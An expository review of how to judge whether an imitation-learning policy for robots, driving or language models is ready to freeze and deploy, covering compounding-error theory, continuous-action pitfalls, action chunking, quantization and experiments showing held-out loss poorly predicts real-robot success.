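# Deciding when an imitation policy is good enough to freeze and deploy

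## What is being decided, and the terms needed

An imitation policy is a model that learns to choose actions from observations by matching the choices of a demonstrator, the person or system whose behaviour it copies. Much of the literature calls the demonstrator "the expert", though the method works the same way when the demonstrator is mediocre. Imitation suits tasks that are easier to show than to score. For example, most people can show a robot arm how to grasp a cup, but very few could write a formula that scores grasps by quality. At some point the policy's makers stop training it, fix its parameters and let it act without the demonstrator. Whether they are right to do so depends on several separate judgements, and evidence that settles one may be of little use for another.

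Imitation policies can control robots, drive simulated cars and generate text. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained policies for a small, cheap robot arm on 12 to 200 recordings of a person operating it to pick up a green ball lying among red ones and drop it in a basket. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a driving policy on about 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's own autopilot. The policy sets throttle, brake and steering twenty times a second. A less obvious example is a language model fine-tuned on written answers. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, describes the situation as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

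### With and without the demonstrator

The simplest way to train an imitation policy is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on recorded demonstrations. The demonstrator's only role is to provide the recordings, which consist of pairs (s, a), where s is a situation and a is what the demonstrator did in it. Training adjusts the policy π to minimise a loss over these pairs. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is −log π(a | s), which is near zero when the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability near one and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

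In interactive imitation learning, the policy acts and the demonstrator labels the situations it reaches or corrects its actions. In the classic version, DAgger, the learner runs its current policy and a human expert then labels the resulting situations with the actions the expert would have taken (*RLIF*, 2023). The learner then trains again on the old and new data combined. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, describes variants in which the robot asks for help in novel or risky situations, or a person takes over when they see it struggling. All of these methods take expert time. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that interactive access to an expert is often expensive or impossible to get, and that learning from recordings alone remains the dominant practice.

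### Where the score comes from and where the policy acts

The extra labels matter because they come from different situations. A rollout is one complete run of the policy, in which each action helps determine the next situation, so s₁ leads to a₁, which leads to s₂, and so on. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in one rollout. A minute of Kieto's simulated driving has H = 1,200.

D(π*) is the distribution of situations that the demonstrator, π*, reaches, and D(π) is the distribution that the policy, π, reaches when it runs alone. Developers usually judge a policy during training by its held-out loss, which is the training loss computed on demonstrations kept out of training, or by its action error, which is the distance between the policy's output and the demonstrator's action on those same demonstrations. Both metrics are averages over D(π*), but the policy encounters D(π) in use.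 A difference between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift, and here the policy's own actions cause it. For example, when a gripper closes a centimetre too far left, the object tilts and the camera shows something that no recording contains, which makes another mistake more likely. This is called compounding error, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the horizon.

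In Cowling's experiment, the configuration with the lowest held-out action error succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts on the real arm. (Its error covered a shorter stretch of motion than the others' did, which made it look somewhat better.) In 96% of its rollouts, the arm never left its rest position. No held-out demonstration could have revealed this, because the demonstrator always moved. In *EndoRSI* (2026), a study of robots for endoscopy, a diagnostic program that ignored the camera and repeated the demonstrator's previous action had lower error than the real candidates. It was useless for autonomous operation, where there is no demonstrator to supply a previous action.

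The quantity that matters in use is therefore the success rate p(π, C), the probability that a rollout of the policy π under operating conditions C completes the task. C is the stated range of places, objects, users and settings in which the policy may act. The notation includes C because the same policy can behave differently when conditions change. When Cowling ran one set of policies in the room's ordinary light, which was dimmer than the light in the recordings, the arm started moving in 2 of 50 rollouts. In brighter light, it started moving in 16 of 50 with the same policies.

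### Stopping, choosing and releasing

People often speak of a model being "done", and the word covers three decisions.

Whether to stop training depends on how much further training would improve the policy. Held-out action error is reasonable evidence of this, since a flat error curve on unseen demonstrations suggests that the policy has learned most of what it can from these data with this method. Cowling endorses using held-out error for this purpose and for catching broken runs.

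A training run produces a series of checkpoints, copies of the model saved along the way, and somebody has to pick one, not always the last. Kieto's training ran for 53 epochs (passes through the data), but the released policy is the checkpoint from epoch 10, even though validation loss roughly halved again afterwards. The candidates may look almost identical offline. Cowling trained one type of policy four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. Held-out action error differed by about 1% between the four policies, but on the robot they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts. Cowling concludes that choosing between seeds or checkpoints requires rollouts on the robot. For checkpoints within a single run, this is partly an extrapolation, because Cowling tested only final checkpoints on the robot. But held-out action error failed to separate these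 four policies, so it is unlikely to do much better on neighbouring checkpoints from one run.

The release decision is whether one specified system is good enough for one specified job. It is separate from choosing a checkpoint, because the best of ten checkpoints can still be unfit to use. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the driverless-car company Waymo makes this decision. Waymo holds reviews at discrete points in time, each for a stated configuration of hardware and software in a particular vehicle for a particular use. Each review draws on twelve criteria, ranging from cybersecurity to predicted collision rates. Hardly any of this appears on a training curve. A team that treats the three decisions as one will tend to take a flat curve as sufficient reason to deploy, even though a policy that never moves the robot's arm may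 produce an equally flat curve.

### Good enough compared with what?

Suppose a robot arm moves glass jars from a bench to a shelf in a room where people also work. It learned from a person who operated it by remote control. Each rollout moves one jar and takes 100 decisions. The arm does 1,000 rollouts a day, so it makes 100,000 decisions daily. Two kinds of failure matter. The arm can drop a jar, which is fairly common, cheap, and quick to show up in testing, or it can strike a person, which is rare and serious. A rollout can deliver its jar intact and still hit someone on the way, so the harm needs a separate rate, q(π, C), which is the probability that a rollout of π under C hits a person.

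There are at least three standards the makers could hold the arm to. They could ask that it do as well as the demonstrator, that it do better than the machine now in use, or that it keep each kind of failure below a fixed limit. Suppose the true rates were these:

| | Jars dropped per 1,000 rollouts | Blows to a person per million rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 5 | 4 |
| Machine now in use | 20 | 2 |
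| Fixed limit | 15 | 1 |
| New policy | 10 | 3 |

On jars, the new policy beats the machine and meets the limit but falls short of the demonstrator. On blows, it beats the demonstrator but does worse than the machine and breaks the limit. At 1,000 rollouts a day, it would strike somebody about once every 333 days, while the limit allows one strike every 1,000 days. Its 99% success rate counts intact deliveries and does not measure the blows in the right-hand column.

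The standard built into the theory is matching the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues measure an imitator π by its rollout regret against the demonstrator π*, J(π*) − J(π), where J is the average total reward a policy earns over a rollout. Matching the demonstrator is also roughly the most that copying can be expected to achieve. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, states that an imitator can at best become as good as its demonstrator. In one exception, Nie damaged a small language model by over-training it, then used it to teach a student on text the student had written. The student scored 46.6% on a set of school mathematics problems, against the teacher's 42.0%. But the original, undamaged model already scored 44.8%, so much of that lead may come from where the student began. The standard also includes the demonstrator's faults, so if the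 person at the remote control swings the arm too close to colleagues, an excellent imitator will do so too.

The natural way to test an update is to compare it with the system in use (the incumbent). Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, write this test as a contract that requires the candidate to beat the incumbent by a set margin on the new task and to fall no more than a small margin below stored earlier policies on the old ones. The result depends on which earlier policy is the reference. In their made-up example, success on a task goes from 0.30 to 0.90 and then to 0.26, so the last policy is only 0.04 below the first but 0.64 below the second. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists a similar rule, "generally at least as good as", among acceptance criteria from other industries. The weakness of comparing with the incumbent is that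 a poor candidate can pass if the incumbent is also poor.

A fixed limit avoids both problems, but somebody has to justify the number. It can also rule out an improvement. If the machine in use struck people five times per million rollouts, the limit in the table would still exclude a policy that struck them three times per million.

Regulators of self-driving cars have had to choose among standards like these. The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes three that the Law Commissions put forward: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The first is stricter than the third, because average drivers include the distracted and the drunk, so a car could pass the third and fail the first. The government proposes the careful and competent standard.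 The Automated Vehicles Act separately calls for roads to be safer with these vehicles than they would otherwise be, which depends partly on whose driving they replace.

Operating conditions also matter when comparing a system with humans. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against comparing a car with a national fatality rate when it will drive only in certain places. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that United Nations and European Union rules both use human driving as the baseline, but only the EU text ties the criterion to the conditions the system is designed for. A developer can also use more than one standard. Waymo's criteria, as Favarò and colleagues describe them, compare predicted collisions with a human benchmark and with the company's earlier releases, and compare improper stops and strandings with target rates.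 A mixture also seems right for the jar arm, with a comparison for broken glass and a limit on blows to people.

### Why freeze at all

Freezing means fixing the policy and its settings so that it no longer learns. This is necessary because a test result describes one fixed policy. If the jar arm completes 1,000 test rollouts on Monday and trains overnight on Monday's corrections, a different policy runs on Tuesday, and the 1,000 rollouts are evidence about its predecessor. Ma and Wu state explicitly that their statistical guarantee holds for frozen policies and frozen scoring, and that changing either during a batch of trials voids it.

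Further training can destroy skills as well as add them. In Ma and Wu's toy simulation, ten object-pushing tasks arrive one after another. A policy that was simply fine-tuned on each new task ended with 28.1% success, compared with 31.4% for a policy that was never updated after the first two tasks. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a system that retrains robot policies from their experience in use. Because each retrained candidate could lose a skill that an earlier update added, the system checks for such losses during a trial period and keeps the current policy as a fallback.

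However, freezing stops a policy from improving. If a frozen arm fumbles a new shape of jar, it will keep fumbling it, up to a thousand times a day, until somebody replaces the policy. In Ma and Wu's simulation, a policy that kept training on a mixture of old and new demonstrations reached 100%, while the frozen policy reached 31.4%. The simulator is deliberately easy, with one action per attempt and no camera, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real robots, but its direction is unsurprising.

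A frozen policy also cannot ask the demonstrator for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) objects that splitting training from deployment assumes situations won't shift once the policy is in use. In its alternative, the imitator never stops learning. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. These probabilities add up to nearly one when the models agree, so the imitator usually acts. The more the models disagree, the more probability is left over, and with that probability the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator. In a toy problem about recommending restaurants to fussy clients, it asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The paper proves that the imitator asks less often over time, and that events very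 unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. The proofs require the true demonstrator to be among the models considered, which the paper concedes is often unrealistic. The scheme also needs a demonstrator who can always be reached, which rules it out for a robot arm working overnight in an empty building.

Waymo's practice lies between the two. The company keeps developing its system, but each new version is a release candidate that goes through its own review before it carries passengers.

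## What error on held-out demonstrations implies about whole rollouts

Nobody corrects a frozen policy's mistakes during a rollout. The easiest evidence to get about those mistakes is the policy's error on held-out demonstrations, which developers can measure before executing any of the policy's actions. Theorems use this error to bound how badly whole rollouts can go. The bound's usefulness depends on which error the developers measured and whether the actions are discrete choices or continuous quantities such as joint angles.

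### One mistake in a thousand decisions

Suppose the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the policy chooses a different action in a fraction e of held-out decisions. If each decision incurs a penalty between 0 and 1, a rollout of H decisions has a total penalty of at most H. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the policy's expected total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most H²e, a classical bound that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell restate in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011).

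Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in situations the demonstrator reaches and the held-out error e still applies. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in H decisions is at most the sum of the chances at each decision, which is He. The held-out demonstrations don't show how the policy behaves after that mistake, so we assume the worst, a cost of H. Multiplying He by H gives the bound H²e.

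Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the bound with a policy that gets completely lost after one error. For the jar arm, imagine that a mistake knocks the jar over. No recording contains a fallen jar, and the arm spends the rest of the rollout grasping at air. If mistakes are independent, the first one comes at decision t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1), and it wastes the remaining H − t + 1 decisions. Summing over t gives the expected waste. With e = 0.001, the results are:

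| Decisions per rollout (H) | Chance of at least one mistake | Expected decisions wasted | Bound, H²e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 1,000 |

The jar arm makes 100 decisions per rollout, so a policy that agrees with the demonstrator 99.9% of the time would go wrong in about 95 of its 1,000 daily rollouts. The bound of 10 wasted decisions per rollout is roughly double the true figure because it counts all 100 decisions as wasted for every mistake, although mistakes happen on average about halfway through. At the same agreement rate, going from 100 decisions to 1,000 multiplies the number wasted per rollout by 75.

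The 9.5% figure assumes that mistakes are independent, but e doesn't measure how they cluster. If the policy gets every decision wrong whenever the jar is blue, and one jar in a thousand is blue, e is still 0.001 but only one rollout a day goes wrong. Developers can check for clustering by measuring the share of held-out demonstrations on which the policy makes at least one mistake. If the demonstrator is deterministic, this share estimates the chance of a faulty rollout without assuming independence.

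Ross and colleagues give examples that reach the quadratic growth, but Rajaraman and colleagues observe that behaviour cloning solves the best-known of these perfectly after a single demonstration. The example shows that a policy with error rate e can reach quadratic growth, but not that training would produce such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues then construct harder problems in which every learner loses at least about |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of possible situations and N is the number of demonstrations. In situations the demonstrations missed, the learner has no information about what to do or where its actions lead. This result assumes that nothing learned in one situation carries over to another, whereas an arm that can grasp one jar has usually learned something about grasping the next. The growth can also be closer to linear when mistakes are recoverable, which interactive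 methods such as DAgger exploit.

### When longer rollouts need no more demonstrations

Foster and colleagues revised the classical picture by asking how many demonstrations a learner needs, instead of what a given error rate implies. Their main bound for a deterministic demonstrator holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward a rollout can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose among. The formula is interesting because it does not include the horizon H. If R is 1, |Π| is a million and δ is 5%, about 14,000 demonstrations bring the gap down to 0.01, whether a rollout has 100 decisions or 10,000. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so the formula is unsuitable for planning data collection.

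The proof compares whole rollouts. Let ρ be the probability that the policy and the demonstrator choose differently at least once in a rollout. The reward gap is at most Rρ, because rollouts where they never differ earn the same reward and the others lose at most R. ρ is the same whichever of the two is in control, since their rollouts coincide until the first difference. The bound therefore avoids the usual penalty for moving from the demonstrator's situations to the policy's own. Log loss helps because minimising its sum over a demonstration is maximum-likelihood estimation on whole rollouts, and by standard theory ρ then shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

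The two results are compatible. The classical argument bounds ρ using e. Every mistake could fall in a different rollout, so ρ can be as large as He. Foster and colleagues bound ρ directly from the number of demonstrations, so no factor of H enters. If only e is known, a longer rollout still has more chances to go wrong. Training curves usually show loss per decision, so the horizon still matters when a developer interprets them.

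The horizon-free result has several conditions:

- Training must minimise log loss. Counting mismatches works equally well if every candidate policy is deterministic and training removes every mismatch, but the guarantee weakens by a factor of H if some remain.
- The policy class must contain the demonstrator. Some setting of the network's parameters has to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly.
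- Total reward must have a limit that does not grow with H. A score of 1 for an intact delivery and 0 otherwise qualifies. If every decision can earn up to 1, then R = H and the gap grows linearly with the horizon.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as neural policies normally do. Otherwise log |Π| itself grows with H, which is how the quadratic result of Rajaraman and colleagues fits in.
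- The demonstrator must be deterministic for the fast 1/n rate. With a noisy one, the gap shrinks only as 1/√n.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on four tasks, varying the horizon in each. The demonstrator was always a neural network, and the imitator had the same architecture but started from new random weights. In Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk, the imitator's shortfall barely changed between 50 and 500 steps. In the Atari game Beamrider, the shortfall shrank slightly at longer horizons, perhaps because each demonstration then contained more data. It grew when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, and grew mildly in a simple driving game. They attribute this growth to the demonstrators becoming more complex at longer horizons, and a rough measure of complexity based on the size of the networks' weights rose accordingly.

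These experiments satisfied the second condition by design, since the imitator and demonstrator shared an architecture. But a person operating the jar arm may feel resistance through the controls or notice a colleague outside the camera's view. A policy that receives only camera images cannot reproduce decisions based on that information, however many recordings it is trained on.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show what can happen when the policy class does not contain the demonstrator. They compare distributions over rollouts by squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). Even if the best available policy is within ε² of the demonstrator, training with log loss can return one whose distance is of order ε²H for rollouts of H steps. In the worst case, where policies can give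 zero probability to actions the demonstrator takes, the loss becomes infinite and training may choose almost any policy. Changing the loss can help, but they prove that any objective that adds up losses step by step can still incur a factor of H. The method they know of that avoids this factor is impractical to compute.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also offers some experimental support. In tasks where the learner observes only part of the situation, the error of behaviour cloning grew strongly with the horizon, and DAgger's grew less. Foster and colleagues got nearly flat results on similar tasks. The contrast suggests that the growth comes mainly from policies that cannot represent the demonstrator, and less from a shortage of demonstrations. For the jar arm, the second condition therefore deserves the most suspicion.

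### What likelihood implies about forbidden acts

The results so far treat all mistakes alike, but the jar arm's makers especially care about it hitting people. If the demonstrator never does a particular thing, the policy's log loss limits how often the policy can do it.

The probability of a whole rollout under a policy π is a product:

P_π = p(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · …

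The factors written p describe the world, and they are the same whoever is acting. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, use this factorisation to show that log-loss training is maximum likelihood over rollouts. It also means that when the demonstrator's probability for a rollout is divided by the policy's, the p factors cancel. Taking logarithms and averaging over the demonstrator's rollouts gives

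D = E_π* [ Σ ( log π*(a_h | s_h) − log π(a_h | s_h) ) ]

where the sum runs over the H decisions. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrator's rollouts to the policy's. (D here is a single number, unlike the distributions of situations D(π) and D(π*).) In words, D is the policy's expected log loss minus the demonstrator's own, added up over a rollout.

Now let q be the probability that a rollout of the policy contains the forbidden act. All the demonstrator's rollouts lie among those without it, and the policy gives that group a total probability of 1 − q. So the average of P_π / P_π* over the demonstrator's rollouts is at most 1 − q. The average of the logarithm of that ratio is −D, and an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Hence −D ≤ log(1 − q), which rearranges to

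q ≤ 1 − exp(−D)

Suppose the excess log loss is 0.001 nats per decision (nats are the units of log loss with natural logarithms). Over 100 decisions, D = 0.1 and the bound is 9.5%. Over 1,000 decisions, D = 1 and the bound is 63%. These bounds match the earlier table because, with a deterministic demonstrator, an error probability of 0.001 gives an excess log loss of −log(0.999), or about 0.001 nats.

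A policy reaches the bound only if all its excess loss comes from the forbidden act. Most of a real policy's excess loss probably comes from harmless differences, such as gripping a jar slightly higher than the person did, so a large D is weak evidence of danger. Only a very small D would be strong evidence of safety. Guaranteeing at most one blow per million rollouts requires a D of no more than about 0.000001 nats, or 0.00000001 nats per decision. In the running example, even D = 0 would not be enough, because the demonstrator strikes someone four times per million rollouts.

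Developers also can't read D directly from the held-out loss, because that loss includes the demonstrator's own randomness. If a person passes a jar to the left or right of an obstacle equally often, even a perfect imitator has a loss of 0.69 nats on that decision. A held-out loss of 0.2 nats per decision could include an excess of 0.001 or 0.1, depending on how predictable the person is. If the demonstrator is artificial, developers can use its action probabilities to calculate the loss due to randomness and subtract it, but a human's action probabilities are unknown. This unknown term cancels when two policies are compared on the same demonstrations, so held-out log loss can estimate which policy has the lower D, but not whether either value is low enough.

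The other obstacle is that a finite held-out set misses rare situations. Suppose a colleague reaches across the bench in one of every 2,000 demonstrator rollouts. The demonstrator always stops, but the policy stops only 1% of the time. A held-out set of 500 demonstrations has a 78% chance of containing no such case, and the measured loss would not reveal the problem. If every failure to stop results in a collision, the policy hits someone about 495 times per million rollouts. Yet this situation contributes only log(100)/2,000, or 0.0023 nats, to the true D of a rollout. If the policy never stopped, D would be infinite, and the loss on the same held-out set would probably still look fine.

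Foster and colleagues state their guarantees in squared Hellinger distance, which is bounded, because log loss has no upper limit. Under their conditions, that distance is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, and a short calculation shows that q cannot exceed that distance. This avoids having to measure D, but it can require many demonstrations. With a million candidate policies and δ = 5%, guaranteeing at most one forbidden act per million rollouts requires about 34 million demonstrations, which would take 92 years to collect at 1,000 a day.

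### When actions are continuous

Everything above assumes that a policy can match the demonstrator's action exactly. That makes sense for words or moves in a game, but a joint angle is a real number, so a learned policy will nearly always be off by a small amount.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows this difficulty with a simple class of functions. From n exact examples, a learner can come within about 1/n of the right answer, yet its expected rate of inexact answers is still 100%. So e = 1, and H²e gives no useful bound. Log loss does no better with a deterministic demonstrator. The demonstrator puts all its probability on a single point, so a policy that spreads its probability over a range has infinite D, and the bound on q becomes 1. Developers have to measure distance from the demonstrator's action instead,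 and then work out how much small distances grow over a rollout.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that rollout errors can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, H, even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially. They assume the system is stable both when nobody acts and when the demonstrator is in control. The learner receives only recorded demonstrations and must return a smooth policy that reacts only to the current situation. Any random noise the policy adds must be the same in every situation. For some problems of this kind, the rollout error is at least a constant times 1.05^H times the achievable error on the demonstrator's situations, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 131 at 100 decisions and about 17,000 at 200. The result holds however the learner uses the recordings to train this type of policy.

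The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the conflict in one dimension. Suppose the policy has drifted by x from where the demonstrator would be. At each step the drift becomes either 1.1x or −1.1x, plus the policy's correction. The demonstrations don't show which sign applies because none of them contains any drift. Near zero, a smooth policy's correction is roughly kx, so the drift is multiplied by 1.1 + k in one system and by −1.1 + k in the other. Choosing k = −1.1 removes the drift in the first system but more than doubles it in the second. No value of k brings both multipliers below 1.1 in size.

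In this illustration the drift grows even if nobody acts, so the systems are not stable. The full proof uses two dimensions, where both systems settle down if left alone. The demonstrations all lie along one direction, and the policy has to copy the demonstrator there. Copying cancels an interaction between the two directions that had kept one of the systems stable. The policy must also choose how to respond to drift in the unrecorded direction, and every choice lets the drift grow in at least one system. At the largest setting the construction allows, the best compromise multiplies the drift by about 1.19 per decision, or 31 times in 20 decisions. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but the policy would then be ignoring the demonstrator where the recordings are clear.

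When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated the construction, plain behaviour cloning performed worse in rollouts as training went on, even though its validation loss fell. Over long rollouts, random commands did better than every policy they trained. They designed the system to be hard, so we can't use the result to estimate how often this happens on real robots, but it does show that a falling validation loss alone can't rule out worsening behaviour.

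### Ways around the exponential bound

Each way around the theorem breaks one of its assumptions. In the one-dimensional illustration, a policy could apply −1.1x at one step and +1.1x at the next. One of the two removes the drift completely, whichever sign is right. This works because the policy no longer always responds to the same situation in the same way.

Action chunking is a more practical way to break that assumption. The policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries them all out before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks prevent exponential growth in error if the system is stable when left alone. In such a system, the growth comes from an imperfect policy repeatedly reacting to the results of its own errors. During a chunk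 the policy cannot react, and the system's stability damps the error.

Many robot arms plausibly meet this requirement, because the policy only issues target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses a common type of controller and defines an index of how strongly action errors accumulate into position errors. The index depends on the controller's gains, which set how hard it corrects, so two arms with the same validation loss can have different risks of straying too far from the intended path. The analysis bounds the loss during rollouts by the validation loss plus a generalisation term. That term has to cover any distribution shift, which is the hard part of the problem.

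Chunking can delay the jar arm's response to people. If each chunk covers ten decisions and a colleague reaches in during the second one, the arm carries out eight more before the policy can respond. Longer chunks may protect better against compounding error, but they also lengthen this delay.

Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, can avoid the problem in another way, because their randomness can vary with the situation. In the one-dimensional illustration, a policy could choose between −1.1x and +1.1x with equal probability at each step. The first action removes the drift, and the second multiplies it by 2.2. The chance that any drift survives t steps is 1 in 2^t, but drift that survives is large. This may be a good trade for average performance but a poor one where rare, severe errors matter most. Simchowitz and colleagues found in simulation that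 diffusion policies did better than plain cloning, and better still with chunking. They also proved that a broad class of smooth random policies still has either exponential growth in error or an error that shrinks more slowly with additional data.

The remaining option is to change the data. If the demonstrations spread out around the usual path, they show the policy how to respond to drift, and plain behaviour cloning is then enough to control errors. Adding noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording is one way to create this spread. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for systems that are unstable when left alone, changing the data is the only one of these options that works in general. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that without such data, error in some systems grows as 2^H over H decisions, whatever the algorithm or policy. Over ten decisions, that is a factor of 1,024.

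### Rounding actions into bins

Some robot models quantize each action, meaning they round it to one of a finite set of values, and predict that value the way a language model predicts the next token. This makes exact matches and a finite log loss possible again.

But this log loss is calculated from recordings in which the demonstrator carried out unrounded actions, while the arm in use carries out rounded ones. Even a policy that predicts the demonstrator's bins perfectly will therefore drift a little, and more demonstrations won't fix this. So a bound of 1 − exp(−D) calculated from the bins does not automatically apply to the arm's real rollouts.

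Cao and Xie work out how much harm the rounding can do. They assume that the dynamics are stable and that the policies are smooth, in the sense that their action probabilities change little between nearby situations. For a demonstrator with some randomness and rewards of up to 1 per decision, the gap is then at most of order

H · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + H² · ε_q

where ε_q is the average rounding error. The first term shrinks with more demonstrations and the second does not. Leaving out constants, H = 100 and ε_q = 0.001 make the second term 10, the same figure as the classical bound gave for a mistake rate of 0.001. This is still far better than exponential growth, and in some cases the H² term disappears for a deterministic demonstrator.

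The choice of bins affects whether the smoothness assumption holds. Fixed bins of equal width limit the rounding error for every action, whereas a quantizer that learns its representative values from the demonstrations may keep the error small only on average. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a smooth demonstrator in which a learned quantizer has a tiny average error on the demonstrator's actions, yet the resulting policy loses a constant fraction of the reward at every step. This can happen despite the small average error because neighbouring situations can fall on opposite sides of a bin boundary and receive very different actions. They therefore recommend fixed bins, especially for copying a deterministic demonstrator.

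They also propose a method that does not need smooth policies and reduces the rounding term from H²ε_q to Hε_q. It trains a model of how situations change, runs the policy inside that model from the real starting situation, and carries out the resulting actions in the real world. The guarantee requires both an accurate model and a stable system. Used over a whole rollout, the method would have the jar arm carry out all 100 actions without using new observations, so it could not stop for a person who walked up after it started.

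## When to stop the training run

Held-out error might show when further training has stopped helping, even though it can't establish that a policy is fit to release. The standard rule in supervised learning, early stopping, uses it this way. Developers compute the held-out loss at regular intervals. At first it falls along with the training loss. Once the model starts to memorise its training examples, the held-out loss levels off or rises while the training loss keeps falling. Developers then stop training and keep the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss.

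The rule assumes that the checkpoint with the lowest loss also performs best, or nearly best. This has some theoretical support for policies trained with log loss, because a lower loss puts a tighter limit on how far rollouts can depart from the demonstrator's, but that limit is usually loose. In one robot study from late 2026, and in several studies of language models, the loss reached its minimum long before the policy reached its best performance. In another robot study, some policies' actions kept getting closer to the demonstrator's long after the loss had started to rise.

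### Four kinds of policy on one arm

The most direct test on a real robot is Cowling's ball-picking experiment, which compared four families of policy. ACT predicts a chunk of actions directly, while Diffusion Policy produces one by refining random noise. SmolVLA and π0.5 are pretrained models that use flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. Cowling trained each family on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, ran 82 of the resulting checkpoints on the arm for 930 rollouts in total, and compared each checkpoint's success with its error on 25 held-out demonstrations.

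Within each family, policies with lower action error tended to succeed more often, with rank correlations between −0.23 and −0.88 (on a scale from −1 to +1). But training on more demonstrations improves both error and success. When Cowling simulated success rates that depended only on the number of demonstrations, the correlations were about as strong (−0.89 for ACT, against −0.88 in the real data). Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, error and success were not reliably correlated. Once the number of demonstrations was known, a policy's error did not help predict its success.

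At 200 demonstrations, policy families with lower action error tended to have lower success rates (rank correlation +0.90). Part of this is an artefact, because predictions get worse further into the future, and ACT's error covers 100 steps of motion while Diffusion Policy's covers 24. Only SmolVLA and π0.5 have errors measured over the same length of motion. Their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%. This fairer comparison is good evidence that action error can't rank families, but weaker evidence that it ranks them backwards.

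### Arms that never start

Almost all of the gap between SmolVLA and π0.5 comes from rollouts in which SmolVLA never left its rest position. This happened in 47% of SmolVLA's rollouts and none of π0.5's. Once the arm was moving, the two succeeded about equally often at 200 demonstrations (71% and 73%). SmolVLA's action error predicted success well among the rollouts that started, with a correlation of −0.81, but it hardly predicted whether the arm would start.

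The likely cause is the idle time at the start of each recording. Suppose each of the jar arm's recordings contains 100 decisions. The arm holds still for the first 20 while the operator gets ready, then first moves at decision 21. The camera shows the same scene at all 21. A policy that always picks the most common action for that scene will hold still, and because the scene then never changes, it will never move. This policy never delivers a jar, even though it can match the demonstrator's actions on 99 out of 100 decisions in held-out recordings.

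Cowling tested this explanation by cutting the idle time from the recordings and retraining Diffusion Policy. Success rose from 5% (2 of 40 rollouts) to 49% (34 of 70). Held-out error got slightly worse, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because trimming also removed the idle frames from the held-out set. Idle time wasn't the only cause, since some policies trained on the trimmed recordings still failed to start, in 9% of rollouts overall, and the dim light in the room made starting less likely.

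Cowling also proposes checking for this failure offline by showing the policy the opening frames, with the arm at rest, and seeing whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. No one has yet tested whether this check predicts whether the arm will start moving in a real run.

The study covers one task on one arm in one laboratory, with only ten rollouts for most checkpoints, so it can't show how common this failure is elsewhere. However, Cowling points to a similar problem in driving, where policies trained on recordings of cars that mostly stay stopped can fail to start moving again.

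### Why a diffusion policy's loss can rise as its actions improve

Cowling also measured held-out error at 700 checkpoints saved during 70 training runs. ACT's loss and action error both fell a little and then stayed flat. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training, so early stopping on the loss would have ended all of their runs there. The loss then climbed to between two and five times its starting value, while action error stayed roughly level with few demonstrations and fell with many, by up to 29%.

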